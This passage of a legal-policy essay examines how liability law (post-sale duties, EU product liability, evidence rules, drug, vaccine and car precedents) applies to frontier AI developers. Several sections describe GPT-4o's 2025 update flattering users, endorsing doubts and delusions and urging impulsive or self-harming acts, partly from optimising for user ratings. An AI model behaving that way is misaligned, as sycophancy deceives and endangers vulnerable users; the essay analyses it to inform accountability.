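An outside evaluator helps because the developer no longer decides alone whether to look for a danger or whether to report it. But until recently, Ramakrishnan observes, evaluators depended on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models, which gave them good reason not to upset the companies. Many had also worked for those companies, including several employees of METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

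Two developers strengthened evaluators' position in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

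Anthropic's arrangement does more to solve the testing dilemma, because people with broad access can investigate problems the company never thought to examine. An agreed scope lets a developer steer evaluators away from subjects that worry its lawyers. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of using four organisations, so it depends less on the judgment or goodwill of any one of them.

A published METR report also makes it hard for a developer to deny that it knew about a flaw, and the victim doesn't have to find the evidence in the company's files. Even if a passage is redacted from the public version, an American court could still order the developer or the evaluator to produce it. The developer can cite the report as credible evidence of care if it acted on the findings, but will find the report very hard to explain to a jury if it ignored them.

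Unlike bank examiners, who have a legal right to enter a bank, METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If claimants start winning cases with evaluators' reports, developers may invite fewer evaluators.

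## Monitoring, updates and withdrawal after release

After releasing a model, a developer keeps learning about it from users' complaints, outside researchers and its own logs. Three separate duties may then apply, besides any incident reports it must make to governments. A duty to monitor requires a company to look for harm its product is causing. A duty to warn requires it to tell people who already have the product about a danger. A duty to repair or recall requires it to fix the product or take it back.

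OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and within about a week it had withdrawn the update and told the public what happened, without being ordered to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update, which reached all users on Friday 25 April, made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

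OpenAI published its account on 2 May. Before the launch, some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and the few users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns and later described this as "the wrong call".

### What American law requires after a sale

Under section 10 of the 1998 Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012) concerned a man who fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack in 2006 and suffered serious injuries. Three years earlier, the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. A Textron lawyer apparently did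 not pass the request on. The judge predicted that New Hampshire would recognise a duty to warn after sale, as courts in many other states had. The claimants had to show four things:

1. Textron knew, or should have known, that the car posed a substantial risk.
2. It could identify the people to warn and could reasonably assume that they did not know of the risk.
3. It could get a warning to them that they could act on.
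4. The risk was great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A developer that hosts a chatbot can usually reach its users easily by showing them all a message in the chatbot. A developer that has published a model's weights may not know who downloaded them, and can do little more than post a notice on the download page.

American law is less demanding about monitoring. The Restatement's commentary treats constant monitoring of products in use as too burdensome for most sellers, though they may have to investigate when they have reason to suspect a serious danger. That reasoning fits a toolmaker that never sees its lathes again much better than a company whose own computers generate every answer its product gives. New Jersey's statute covers dangers that a company "reasonably should discover" after the product leaves its control, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*, so a developer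 there could not safely ignore its own logs.

A duty to recall is rarer still. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, argues that judge-made law never requires a recall unless the government has ordered one. Section 11 of the Restatement states nearly the same rule, but it also makes a company liable if it carelessly carries out a voluntary recall. One of the ChatGPT suits includes a similar claim, negligent undertaking, which applies when someone takes on the task of protecting others and does it carelessly. A developer that promises to monitor for users in crisis could face such a claim if it then ignores the alerts.

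The rule against compulsory recalls suits products the company no longer has. Finding and collecting 50,000 old golf cars is expensive, and their owners may refuse to give them up. A developer can switch off a hosted model on its own, and it is still supplying the model to the public until it does. A court would probably judge that continued supply under the ordinary rules of negligence and product liability, not as a failure to recall.

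### The German duty to observe products in use

German courts go further and impose a duty on manufacturers, under the general law on fault, to monitor their products after sale (*Produktbeobachtungspflicht*). Manufacturers must collect and assess complaints and also look for information themselves, for example in accident reports and scientific journals.

The duty extends to what other companies add to the product. In 1986, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in a case about a motorcyclist who had died after his Honda became unstable at high speed. A previous owner had fitted a handlebar fairing made by another company. The court held that a manufacturer may have to watch for, and warn about, dangers from combining its product with other companies' accessories. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer would have to pay attention to the apps that other companies build on its model.

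A manufacturer's duty to respond to a danger depends on what will protect people. In 2008 the same court rejected a claim by an insurer that had paid to make electrically adjustable nursing beds safer and wanted the manufacturer to reimburse it. The court reasoned that a manufacturer must avert danger but need not give the buyer a flawless product at its own expense. It accepted, however, that a warning is sometimes not enough, for instance if owners are likely to ignore it and endanger others.

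The European Union's PLD leaves this duty in place, so a company whose equipment a model damages could still rely on it.

### Defects that appear after release

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after it put the product into circulation. The PLD keeps this defence, except for defects caused by software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, where these were within the manufacturer's control. If the manufacturer keeps control after release, the court can also judge the product by the safety people were entitled to expect when that control ended. A developer controls a hosted model until it shuts the model down.

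Suppose a developer again offers a model both as a hosted service and as a free download, this time from January 2027. In March it updates the hosted version, which then begins to endorse users' delusions, and a man acting on one of those delusions attacks his brother. Under the PLD, the developer cannot defend itself by proving that the model was safe in January. Under American law, the brother does not need a special post-sale rule, because the developer was supplying the updated model at the time. He can challenge the model's design or how the developer tested the update.

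Suppose researchers show in May that a model's safeguards fail in very long conversations. The developer has a fix but postpones it, and in July a girl harms herself after such a conversation. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive (PLD), she can base her claim on the missing update. If the developer releases a safer version in August, that alone will not prove that the July version was defective, but the researchers' results may. In the United States, she could argue that the developer should have warned her or was careless to keep running a model it knew was dangerous.

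A boy suffers the same harm in July while using a copy he downloaded in January. Nobody can recall his copy. The weakness was in the weights from the start, so the developer can't claim it arose later. Its best argument in Europe is the development-risks defence, as in the earlier example of a downloaded copy. If the developer had published a corrected version that the boy never installed, the recitals to the PLD would protect it from a claim about the missing update, though not necessarily from one about the original flaw.

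### Whether it pays to keep control

Giving up control reduces what a developer has to do later, but it also removes the developer's means of preventing harm. An example with invented figures compares the two effects under the PLD. A model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that comes to light soon after release. If the developer hosts the model, a fix costs $10 million, and the flaw does $50 million of harm before the fix is ready. If the developer has published the weights and can no longer update them, the flaw does $200 million of harm. The table assumes that victims can prove their claims and that the developer can pay.

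| | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Expected cost of fixing the flaw | $0.5 million | None |
| Developer's expected cost, if the flaw was discoverable at release | $3 million | $10 million |
| Developer's expected cost, if it was not | $3 million | None |

Keeping control saves the developer $7 million if the flaw counts as discoverable at release and costs it $3 million if it doesn't. The developer would therefore host the model if it expected more than 30% of such flaws to count as discoverable. Potential victims are better off with the hosted model either way. Attacks are hard to trace to a downloaded model, which makes giving up control more attractive to the developer than these figures suggest.

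Several rules besides the PLD support the view that the law penalizes developers for keeping control of their models. A developer that can identify its users has to warn them, and claimants can use what it learns by monitoring them. However, a jury in a negligence case may find that publishing the weights was itself careless. That argument is weaker under the PLD, where the court judges the product's safety rather than the decision to publish it.

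Courts could also narrow the gap by holding that developers who regularly publish improved weights still control the old ones, even though they can't force anyone to install the new version. Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, courts would consider whether a developer monitored, updated or withdrew its model. The bill would also normally keep a developer that released weights liable as the manufacturer if someone modified them in a way the developer should have expected.

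### Repairs as evidence of fault

A developer that fixes a model may worry that jurors will treat the fix as an admission of fault. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using a measure the defendant took after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning, if the measure would have made the injury less likely. The drafters reasoned that people make repairs even after accidents that were nobody's fault. More importantly, they did not want the law to discourage companies from making products safer.

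A claimant can still use the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. She can also use it to prove ownership, control or the feasibility of a precaution, but only if the company disputes that point. The drafters cite a road contractor that put up warning signs after an accident, which helped show that it controlled that stretch of road. If OpenAI told a jury that nobody could have corrected GPT-4o quickly, a claimant could answer that the company once did so in a day. OpenAI could keep that evidence out by conceding that a quick correction was feasible.

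The rule protects only what a company does after the injury. In *West v. Bell Helicopter, et al* (2013), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, a pilot blamed an electronic control unit for an engine failure that forced him down in a residential street. The judge excluded evidence of upgrades the manufacturers made after the crash, but agreed that the rule did not cover evidence that they had already been considering upgrades before it. Similarly, the rule would not protect a memo proposing a new safeguard for a model if someone was harmed while the company was deciding whether to adopt it.

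McQuillan (2023) explains in *Limiting Limited Liability* that courts disagree about whether to exclude evidence of later repairs that had nothing to do with the injury. In 2007, a federal appeals court ruled that a company's motive for changing a warning label was irrelevant. In a 2021 case about hernia mesh, however, a federal judge in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. This matters for AI because developers replace models every few months, often to make them cheaper or more capable. To keep a replacement out of evidence in the Ohio court, a developer might have to show that it replaced the model because of the danger, which it may not want to admit.

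State courts follow their own rules, and California's protect manufacturers less. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974), a vehicle had plunged 500 feet into a canyon, and its maker later switched from aluminium to iron gearboxes. The Supreme Court of California let the jury hear about the switch because the state's rule against evidence of later repairs covers negligence but not strict liability. The court thought it unrealistic to expect a mass producer to leave a product unsafe, and risk countless new lawsuits, just to keep one repair out of evidence. The dissenting judge replied that car companies make hundreds of changes every year, few of which are admissions of a defect.

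| | Can a fix after the injury help prove a defect? |
|---|---|
| Federal courts | No |
| California | Yes for strict liability, no for negligence |
| Hawaii | Yes |
| Texas | No, but a written notice telling a buyer about the defect can |
| EU, under the PLD | A recall or similar safety measure can, but a better later version is not enough by itself |

The Hawaii and Texas entries come from *Rule 407 Subsequent remedial measures* (Hawaii Revised Statutes, 1980) and *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* (Texas Rules of Evidence). Under the Texas rule, a company that warns past buyers of a defect gives them evidence they can use against it. The EU Product Liability Directive (PLD) gives developers some reason to describe a safety fix as an ordinary upgrade, although its recitals state that a recall does not create a presumption of defect.

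The court's reasoning in *Ault* is persuasive for a widely used model, but only if the flaw would otherwise last for some time. Suppose a developer already faces ten claims of $5 million each, and withdrawing the model would raise each claimant's chance of winning from 30% to 50%, adding $10 million to the developer's expected liability. If leaving the model in use would produce two more such claims a week, it would add $3 million a week, so withdrawal would be cheaper if the flaw would otherwise last more than a little over three weeks. A developer that planned to replace the model within two weeks anyway might be tempted to wait, but the federal rule removes that temptation.

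### Incident reviews and test results

Rule 407 generally does not cover a company's investigation of what went wrong. In *Rigsbee v. City County of Honolulu* (2019), a case about a death in the line of duty, a federal district judge admitted the internal investigation report except for its recommendations. The law firm Goldberg Segalla (2021) cites an Illinois ruling that a party's own analysis is admissible even if it leads to a repair. Tests run after an injury should also fall outside the rule, since they help a company decide whether to act but do not themselves make anything safer.

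The rule therefore protects the repair, which a developer usually has strong reasons to make anyway, but not the written review, which it could easily skip. Protecting the review would do more for AI safety, because other developers learn more from a candid account of a failure than from the fact that someone fixed it. In its account of the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI said it had decided to start testing updates for sycophancy and explained why staff had overridden the testers' doubts. A federal judge would probably exclude the decision if a claimant offered it as proof of fault, but the explanation would probably be admissible, subject to other rules of evidence.

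### Who can use the GPT-4o rollback

Two suits filed in San Francisco in June 2026 show why the date of the injury matters. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o endorsed Lines's belief that he was Jesus Christ and encouraged his suicide attempt in March 2025. The complaint quotes OpenAI's later admission that the model's responses had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing the April update, released four weeks after Lines's injury. The rollback does not help him much, because it restored an earlier version of the model he was already using. The new sycophancy tests are more relevant. Under *Ault*, he might be able to use them for his strict liability claims, though they are better evidence about OpenAI's care than about the model's design.

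Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a 24-year-old woman who took her own life in July 2025, about two months after OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o. Her mother alleges that OpenAI kept updating the model without adequate safeguards. Rules that exclude evidence of later repairs don't cover the rollback, because it happened before the death. The mother can use it to argue that OpenAI knew its model could be dangerously agreeable and could replace it within a day. OpenAI can use the same events to show that it was monitoring the model and acted quickly. The outcome may depend on whether the restored version and later updates still had the problem.

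A company that stops a model before release avoids most of these difficulties, because a model the public never used cannot have injured a customer. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. But if an older model still in service has the same flaw, the decision to withhold the new one could help prove that the company knew about it.

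## What liability did to drugs and vaccines

The law requires drug companies to test a new product on a few people, then on more, and to keep watching for harm once it is on sale. Frontier AI developers do much of this by choice. American drug companies also face lawsuits from injured patients, so drugs offer decades of evidence about what liability adds to a staged release. But regulators and courts both push companies to be careful, so it is hard to tell which caused a given improvement.

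### A staged release required by law

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. Approval usually follows three phases of human trials. *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (Groban, 2026), a Supreme Court of California opinion about two HIV drugs, describes these phases. The last column gives the FDA's estimates.

| Phase | People | Main purpose | Share of drugs that go further |
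|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 80 | Basic safety and dosage | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Signs that the drug works, short-term side effects | About 33% |
| III | Several hundred to several thousand, over one to four years | Whether benefits outweigh risks | 25–30% |

Even phase III trials miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of producing at least one case (1 − 0.9999^3,000). If five million people then take the drug, about 500 will suffer the side effect. Manufacturers therefore have to keep collecting reports of harm after approval.

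The effect of liability depends on how much the regulator already requires. Suppose a drug has passed every required trial, and one more safety study would cost $10 million and prevent $15 million of harm. A company that expects to pay for more than two thirds of the harm will run the study. But if the regulator had already required every study worth running, liability could only make the drug more expensive or keep it off the market. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where liability changed and regulation stayed much the same.

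### Thalidomide and the German medicines law

In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative. West Germany did not require approval for new drugs, and the company advertised thalidomide as exceptionally safe. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns, and Grünenthal withdrew it within two weeks. It had harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, roughly half of them in West Germany.

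American law at the time let a company sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) recounts. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept asking thalidomide's American distributor for more evidence, and the company never got approval. But it had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research. The doctors passed them on to about 20,000 patients, and the FDA traced 17 births with deformities to the drug. In 1962 Congress made manufacturers prove that a new drug was safe and effective before they could sell it.

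Victims in both countries could sue a careless company, so the difference between 17 children and several thousand is evidence for requiring approval, not for liability. The American case also shows that pilots need proper records. Many of the doctors kept none, so the company learned very little from exposing 20,000 people.

The German criminal trial of Grünenthal's staff ended in 1970 without a verdict, after the company had agreed to pay 100 million marks. It would have been hard to prove that the company should have discovered the danger, because drug companies did not yet routinely test drugs on pregnant animals. In 1976 parliament responded with a medicines law that introduced an approval requirement and liability without fault. A manufacturer must pay if a medicine, used as intended, has harmful effects that medical science considers unacceptable. It cannot use the development-risks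 defence, so it is liable even for dangers that nobody could have discovered.

In exchange, the law capped a manufacturer's total liability at 200 million marks per medicine and required it to have insurance or similar cover. The cap partly answers the argument that nobody can insure unknown dangers, because an insurer can at least calculate its worst possible loss. The law is much weaker evidence about safety, since few patients won. They failed mainly because they could not prove that a medicine had caused their illness, and in 2002 parliament added a presumption of causation and a right to information from the manufacturer.

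### Why American courts protect drug designs

American courts gave drug companies more protection than other manufacturers. The protection comes from comment k, a note to the strict liability rule in the American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement, which deals with "unavoidably unsafe products" that nobody yet knows how to make safe but that are worth having anyway. Its main example is the rabies vaccine, which could do serious damage but was given to people who would otherwise die. Such a product is not defective if the company made it properly and gave proper warnings. The note also covers new and experimental drugs for which there has been too little time to establish safety.

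The leading application is Mosk's opinion in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), which covered 69 California cases in which women alleged that DES, a hormone prescribed to their mothers to prevent miscarriage, had injured them in the womb. The Supreme Court of California unanimously refused to apply strict liability to the drug's design. It held that a drug company is liable only if it made the drug improperly or failed to warn of dangers that it knew about or that science could have revealed.

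Mosk accepted that extra testing would sometimes make a drug safer, but thought patients would usually lose more from the delay. He also worried that fear of large judgments would discourage research and raise prices. DES itself was a poor example of the harm from delay, because a controlled trial published in 1953 had found that it did not prevent miscarriages. Doctors still prescribed it to pregnant women until the early 1970s.

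Mosk's evidence came mostly from the defendants. They pointed to Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, which its manufacturer withdrew in 1983 when insurance cost almost as much as the drug earned. Bendectin is a good example because later research did not find that it caused birth defects, and the same combination of ingredients returned to the American market in 2013. But Mosk noted that these problems arose when nearly every state already used the more lenient rule in comment k, and he concluded that a stricter rule would make matters worse. The example also shows that replacing strict liability with negligence does not by itself stop weak claims from driving out a useful product.

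Mosk admitted that it seemed unjust to give the makers of thalidomide the same protection as the makers of penicillin. A lower court had tried to distinguish such cases by having a judge decide for each drug whether its benefits justified special treatment. The Supreme Court of California rejected this approach because a company could not know before launch which rule would apply, and because two judges might disagree about the same drug.

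### A drug that nobody should take

Comment k assumes that a drug benefits some patients, but *Lance v. Wyeth* (Saylor, 2014) concerned one that allegedly benefited none. Catherine Lance took Redux, a diet pill, for several months in 1997 and died of a lung disease in 2004. Her mother argued that Wyeth should never have sold Redux because no warning could have made it acceptable. She did not challenge the warnings themselves.

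Wyeth argued that patients could sue a drug company only for impurities or inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania observed that this would protect a company that knowingly sold a useless and dangerous drug. Wyeth also argued that more liability would hold back research, but the court found that Wyeth had offered no data and had ignored the value of its patents.

FDA approval did not decide the case either. The agency had approved Redux in 1996 and refused a petition to withdraw it in August 1997, a month before Wyeth took it off the market. But the court accepted that the claim would be harder to make against a drug that was still approved and prescribed.

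The 1998 Restatement has a similar rule, under which a drug's design is defective only if no well-informed doctor would prescribe it to any class of patients. This is a very low standard. A drug that helps one patient in 100 and harms the rest would pass, because doctors are expected to identify the patients it helps.

### Who is responsible for the label

Drug companies have often argued that an approved label should protect them from claims that its warnings were inadequate. This argument relies on pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Wyeth made it in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein, a method known as IV push. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm.

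Wyeth's label warned about the danger of injecting the drug into an artery but did not tell clinicians to use a drip, which almost eliminates that danger. Wyeth had known since 1967 of an amputation caused this way, and at least 20 had occurred before Levine's. A jury awarded her $7.4 million.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award by six votes to three. An FDA rule allowed a company to strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. The majority added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that companies knew more about their own products than the agency did. It said lawsuits uncover unknown dangers and encourage companies to disclose risks promptly.

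Later rulings narrowed this protection for patients. BioCentury's *Supreme Court rules for preemption on generics* (2011) reports a five-to-four decision that patients cannot sue generic drug makers over their labels, because those companies may not change a label on their own. In 2013 the court extended this to claims about a generic drug's design that depend on its warnings. Justia's *Mut. Pharma. Co. v. Bartlett* (2013) explains that the maker could not redesign the drug because a generic must have the same active ingredient as the original. Two patients with the same injury from the same drug can therefore have different rights, depending on whether the pharmacist gave them the brand-name or generic version. California has partly addressed this by making the original manufacturer responsible for warnings that generic companies must copy.

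A 2019 ruling on original manufacturers is more interesting as a model for disclosure. According to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*, a company can avoid a claim by showing that the FDA would have rejected the warning. To show this, the company must have fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning and the agency must then have refused it, so a company that withholds a bad result gets no protection.

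### What the Vioxx lawsuits revealed

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients the following year, 20 people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with four taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added the trial's results to the label in 2002, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes in patients taking Vioxx as in those taking a placebo. By then about 20 million Americans had taken it.

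Thousands of patients sued, and their lawyers obtained documents that Merck would not have published. The first trial's journal article had left out three heart attacks, which the FDA put on its website in February 2001. One memo the lawyers obtained revealed that two of the article's authors had known about the heart attacks early enough to include them.

In 2008 Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used other documents from the litigation to examine two trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory problems. In April 2001 an internal analysis had counted 34 deaths among patients taking Vioxx and 12 in a placebo group of about the same size. Merck did not give the FDA that analysis promptly. The figures it sent in July used a different counting method and showed 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo. A third set of documents showed that Merck's marketing staff had designed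 one Vioxx trial largely to get family doctors used to prescribing the drug.

This supports the U.S. Supreme Court's view that lawsuits reveal what companies know, but the information came too late to protect the patients. Merck withdrew Vioxx because of its own clinical trial, and the most damaging analysis became public seven years after Merck produced it. The litigation was also expensive. Merck spent more than $1 billion on its defence and won most of the cases that reached a verdict, then settled the rest for $4.85 billion in 2007. A judge limited the claimants' lawyers to 32% of their clients' awards, or about $1.5 billion in all.

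The settlement equalled about two years of Vioxx sales. A manager deciding in 2001 whether to publish the deaths would have weighed the certain loss of those sales against an uncertain payment several years away.

### Holding back a safer drug

The *Gilead* case concerned the opposite complaint, that a company had been too slow to release a drug. Gilead began selling an HIV drug, TDF, in 2001. It had also invented a related drug, TAF, and compared them in a two-week trial in which 20 people took TAF and 10 took TDF. It stopped work on TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015, two years before its patent on TDF was due to expire.

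Roughly 23,000 people sued Gilead, according to Orrick's *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court* (2026). They said that TDF had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth, and that Gilead had shelved TAF, a drug it knew to be safer, so that it could profit from each patent in turn. Gilead answered that the small trial had not shown TAF to be better. The company said that if the trial had, TAF would have attracted new patients and earned Gilead an extra $1 billion.

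The plaintiffs accepted that TDF was not defective, and they lost on 3 August 2026. Groban wrote that a company cannot know from a trial of 30 people that one drug is safer than another. TAF might have failed in phase III, the FDA might have rejected it, or a patient's doctor might have preferred TDF. Gilead had estimated that finishing the work would cost about $100 million.

The majority also feared that such a duty would discourage testing. A company that had to keep developing a drug after an encouraging early result might decide not to study backup drugs. AI developers face the same problem when their internal tests may later help claimants. But the majority based this prediction largely on briefs by Gilead and its supporters, not on data about how companies had behaved. Justice Evans dissented, arguing that a jury should decide what Gilead knew and whether it had delayed unreasonably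 to increase its profits.

Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* points out that the court's reasoning depends heavily on the fact that TAF was unapproved and had not been tested at scale. The court also left open what the rule should be in other industries.

Suppose an AI developer finishes a version of its chatbot that responds better to suicidal users, but delays it for six months because it costs more to run. The developer needs nobody's approval and could test the new version on old conversations within days, so most of Groban's reasons would not apply. The family of a user who died in the meantime would also dispute that the old version was sound, citing the new one as proof that a safer design was feasible. The ruling should therefore help a developer that drops a partly tested idea much more than one that delays a finished improvement.

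### Liability and research

Courts have mostly guessed at how liability affects research. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) measured the effect by comparing what American manufacturing businesses paid for liability insurance in the early 1980s with what they spent on research. Higher liability costs went with more product research when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

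That pattern is plausible because a company facing moderate claims can save money by designing a safer product, while one facing enormous claims may be better off leaving the market. But the study compared many kinds of manufacturers, most of which didn't need approval for new products, so it is only indirect evidence about drugs.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo report a cleaner test in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company, Vitek, were failing in large numbers, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all of these cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, which the FDA also regulated. Implant patents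 fell by about a third relative to the others. The suppliers themselves did not produce significantly fewer inventions, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business.

Patents do not measure safety, and some of the missing implants may have been bad. Still, the study shows that liability can stop a supplier from serving a market without making the products in that market safer. Congress gave suppliers of implant materials protection from liability in 1998.

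Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells one general product to thousands of other businesses. If a medical app paid it $50,000 a year but exposed it to the risk of $10 million claims, the developer might refuse to supply medical apps. Unlike DuPont, which could not see what happened to its Teflon inside a patient, a developer that hosts its model can watch how the app uses it and fix problems.

### The vaccine bargain

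Vaccines came closest to the collapse that Mosk feared. In the 1980s many parents blamed the whooping-cough part of the combined DTP vaccine for their children's seizures and brain damage. Mosk reported that lawsuits rose from one in 1978 to 219 in 1985, and that the price of a dose rose from 11 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986, of which $8 was an insurance reserve. Only two manufacturers remained. Richard Manning's *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994) attributes most of the price rise to litigation. Later research found little support for the idea that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage, so much of this money probably paid for injuries that had other causes.

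In 1986 Congress replaced most vaccine-injury lawsuits with a compensation fund. A family files a claim against the government and doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. An official table lists recognised injuries for each vaccine, with a period in which the first symptoms must appear. If a child's injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose, now 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the awards. The law caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000.

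The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 made it easier for families to claim compensation, but the awards are smaller. Families can still reject an award and sue, but not over unavoidable side effects of a vaccine that was properly made and came with proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court read this limit as barring all claims about a vaccine's design. The Act gave manufacturers predictable costs and generally protects them from punitive damages, unless they wrongfully withheld information from the FDA. It also requires doctors to report certain reactions to a national database.

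In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (2009), Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman used this change to separate the effects of liability from those of regulation, because manufacturers' liability fell sharply while the FDA's approval requirement stayed in place. They found that prices fell and vaccines did not become less safe. This supports their argument that liability adds cost without adding much safety when a regulator already requires enough testing.

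Vaccines are a favourable case for that argument, because companies test them in large trials and officials watch closely for reactions. A whooping-cough vaccine with milder side effects replaced the old one during the 1990s, after most of the legal pressure had gone. That suggests companies did not need lawsuits to keep improving vaccines, although the lawsuits of the 1980s may have helped to start that improvement.

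### What carries over to AI

The finding about vaccines depends on a strong regulator, and developers do not need approval from any American agency to release a frontier model. Exempting them from liability now would remove one of the few outside pressures on them. If an agency began approving models, the 2019 ruling on drug labels would be a better guide than a general exemption, because the ruling protects a company only from claims about risks that the company fully disclosed and the agency considered.

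Drug trials also work because each one asks a narrow question, such as whether a certain dose helps people with a certain disease. A developer could run a similar trial of a model that reads X-rays. But if a trial found that a general-purpose model responds well to suicidal users, developers would still not know whether it helps people hack computers. Drug trials can also miss harms from uses they did not test. Pondimin, another Wyeth diet drug, had been available since the 1970s but became popular only in the 1990s, when doctors began combining it with a second drug, and reports of heart damage followed. Such new combinations are rare in medicine, but people connect AI models to new tools every day.

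American drug law can allow dangerous products partly because a doctor decides who gets them. A model that finds flaws in software may be valuable to a bank's security team but dangerous in almost anyone else's hands. No doctor controls access to such a model, so the developer has to decide who gets it, as Anthropic does by making organisations apply for Claude Mythos. A developer that doesn't screen users in this way has a weak claim to the leniency of comment k.

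Side effects are also easier to measure than misuse. A drug that harms one trial patient in 1,000 will probably harm a similar share of similar patients after approval. Criminals look for whatever testing missed, so a developer may find no misuse in a pilot with trusted customers and still learn little about what will happen on general release. Rare accidental harms, like rare side effects, can go unseen in a small trial, but a developer that hosts its model can look for them in its logs, while a drug company has to wait for doctors to report side effects.

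A compensation fund would be harder to copy. The vaccine table works because a seizure soon after an injection is a recognisable event. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot caused a suicide or which model was used in a cyberattack. A fund could pay victims without settling these questions, but then it could not charge each developer for the harm its own model did.

Vaccines also protect people who never take them, which gave Congress a strong reason to keep manufacturers in business. There is a similar case for protecting the developer of a model that helps researchers design medicines. But a model that makes it easier to build a biological weapon endangers people who never use it, and shielding its developer from liability would leave those who are harmed to bear their own losses.

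## What liability did to cars and self-driving systems

In the United States, a carmaker can sell a new model without prior approval. It certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if a defect turns up later. Mashaw and Harfst (2017) report that the agency has also come to rely on non-binding guidance and voluntary agreements with the industry. Lawsuits therefore play a larger role in the safety of cars than of drugs, which makes cars a closer comparison for frontier AI.

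### The Ford Pinto

Ford began designing the Pinto in 1968, aiming for a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and sold for no more than $2,000. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), it was a rush project in which styling came before engineering. Because of the styling, Ford put the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In Ford's own tests, impacts at 21 miles per hour punctured the tank. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe when a larger car hit the Pinto from behind at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Harley Copp, Ford's former head of crash testing, testified that senior managers knew all this and went ahead to save money.

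In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at roughly 30 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded him $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge told him to accept $3.5 million in punitive damages or face a new trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result.

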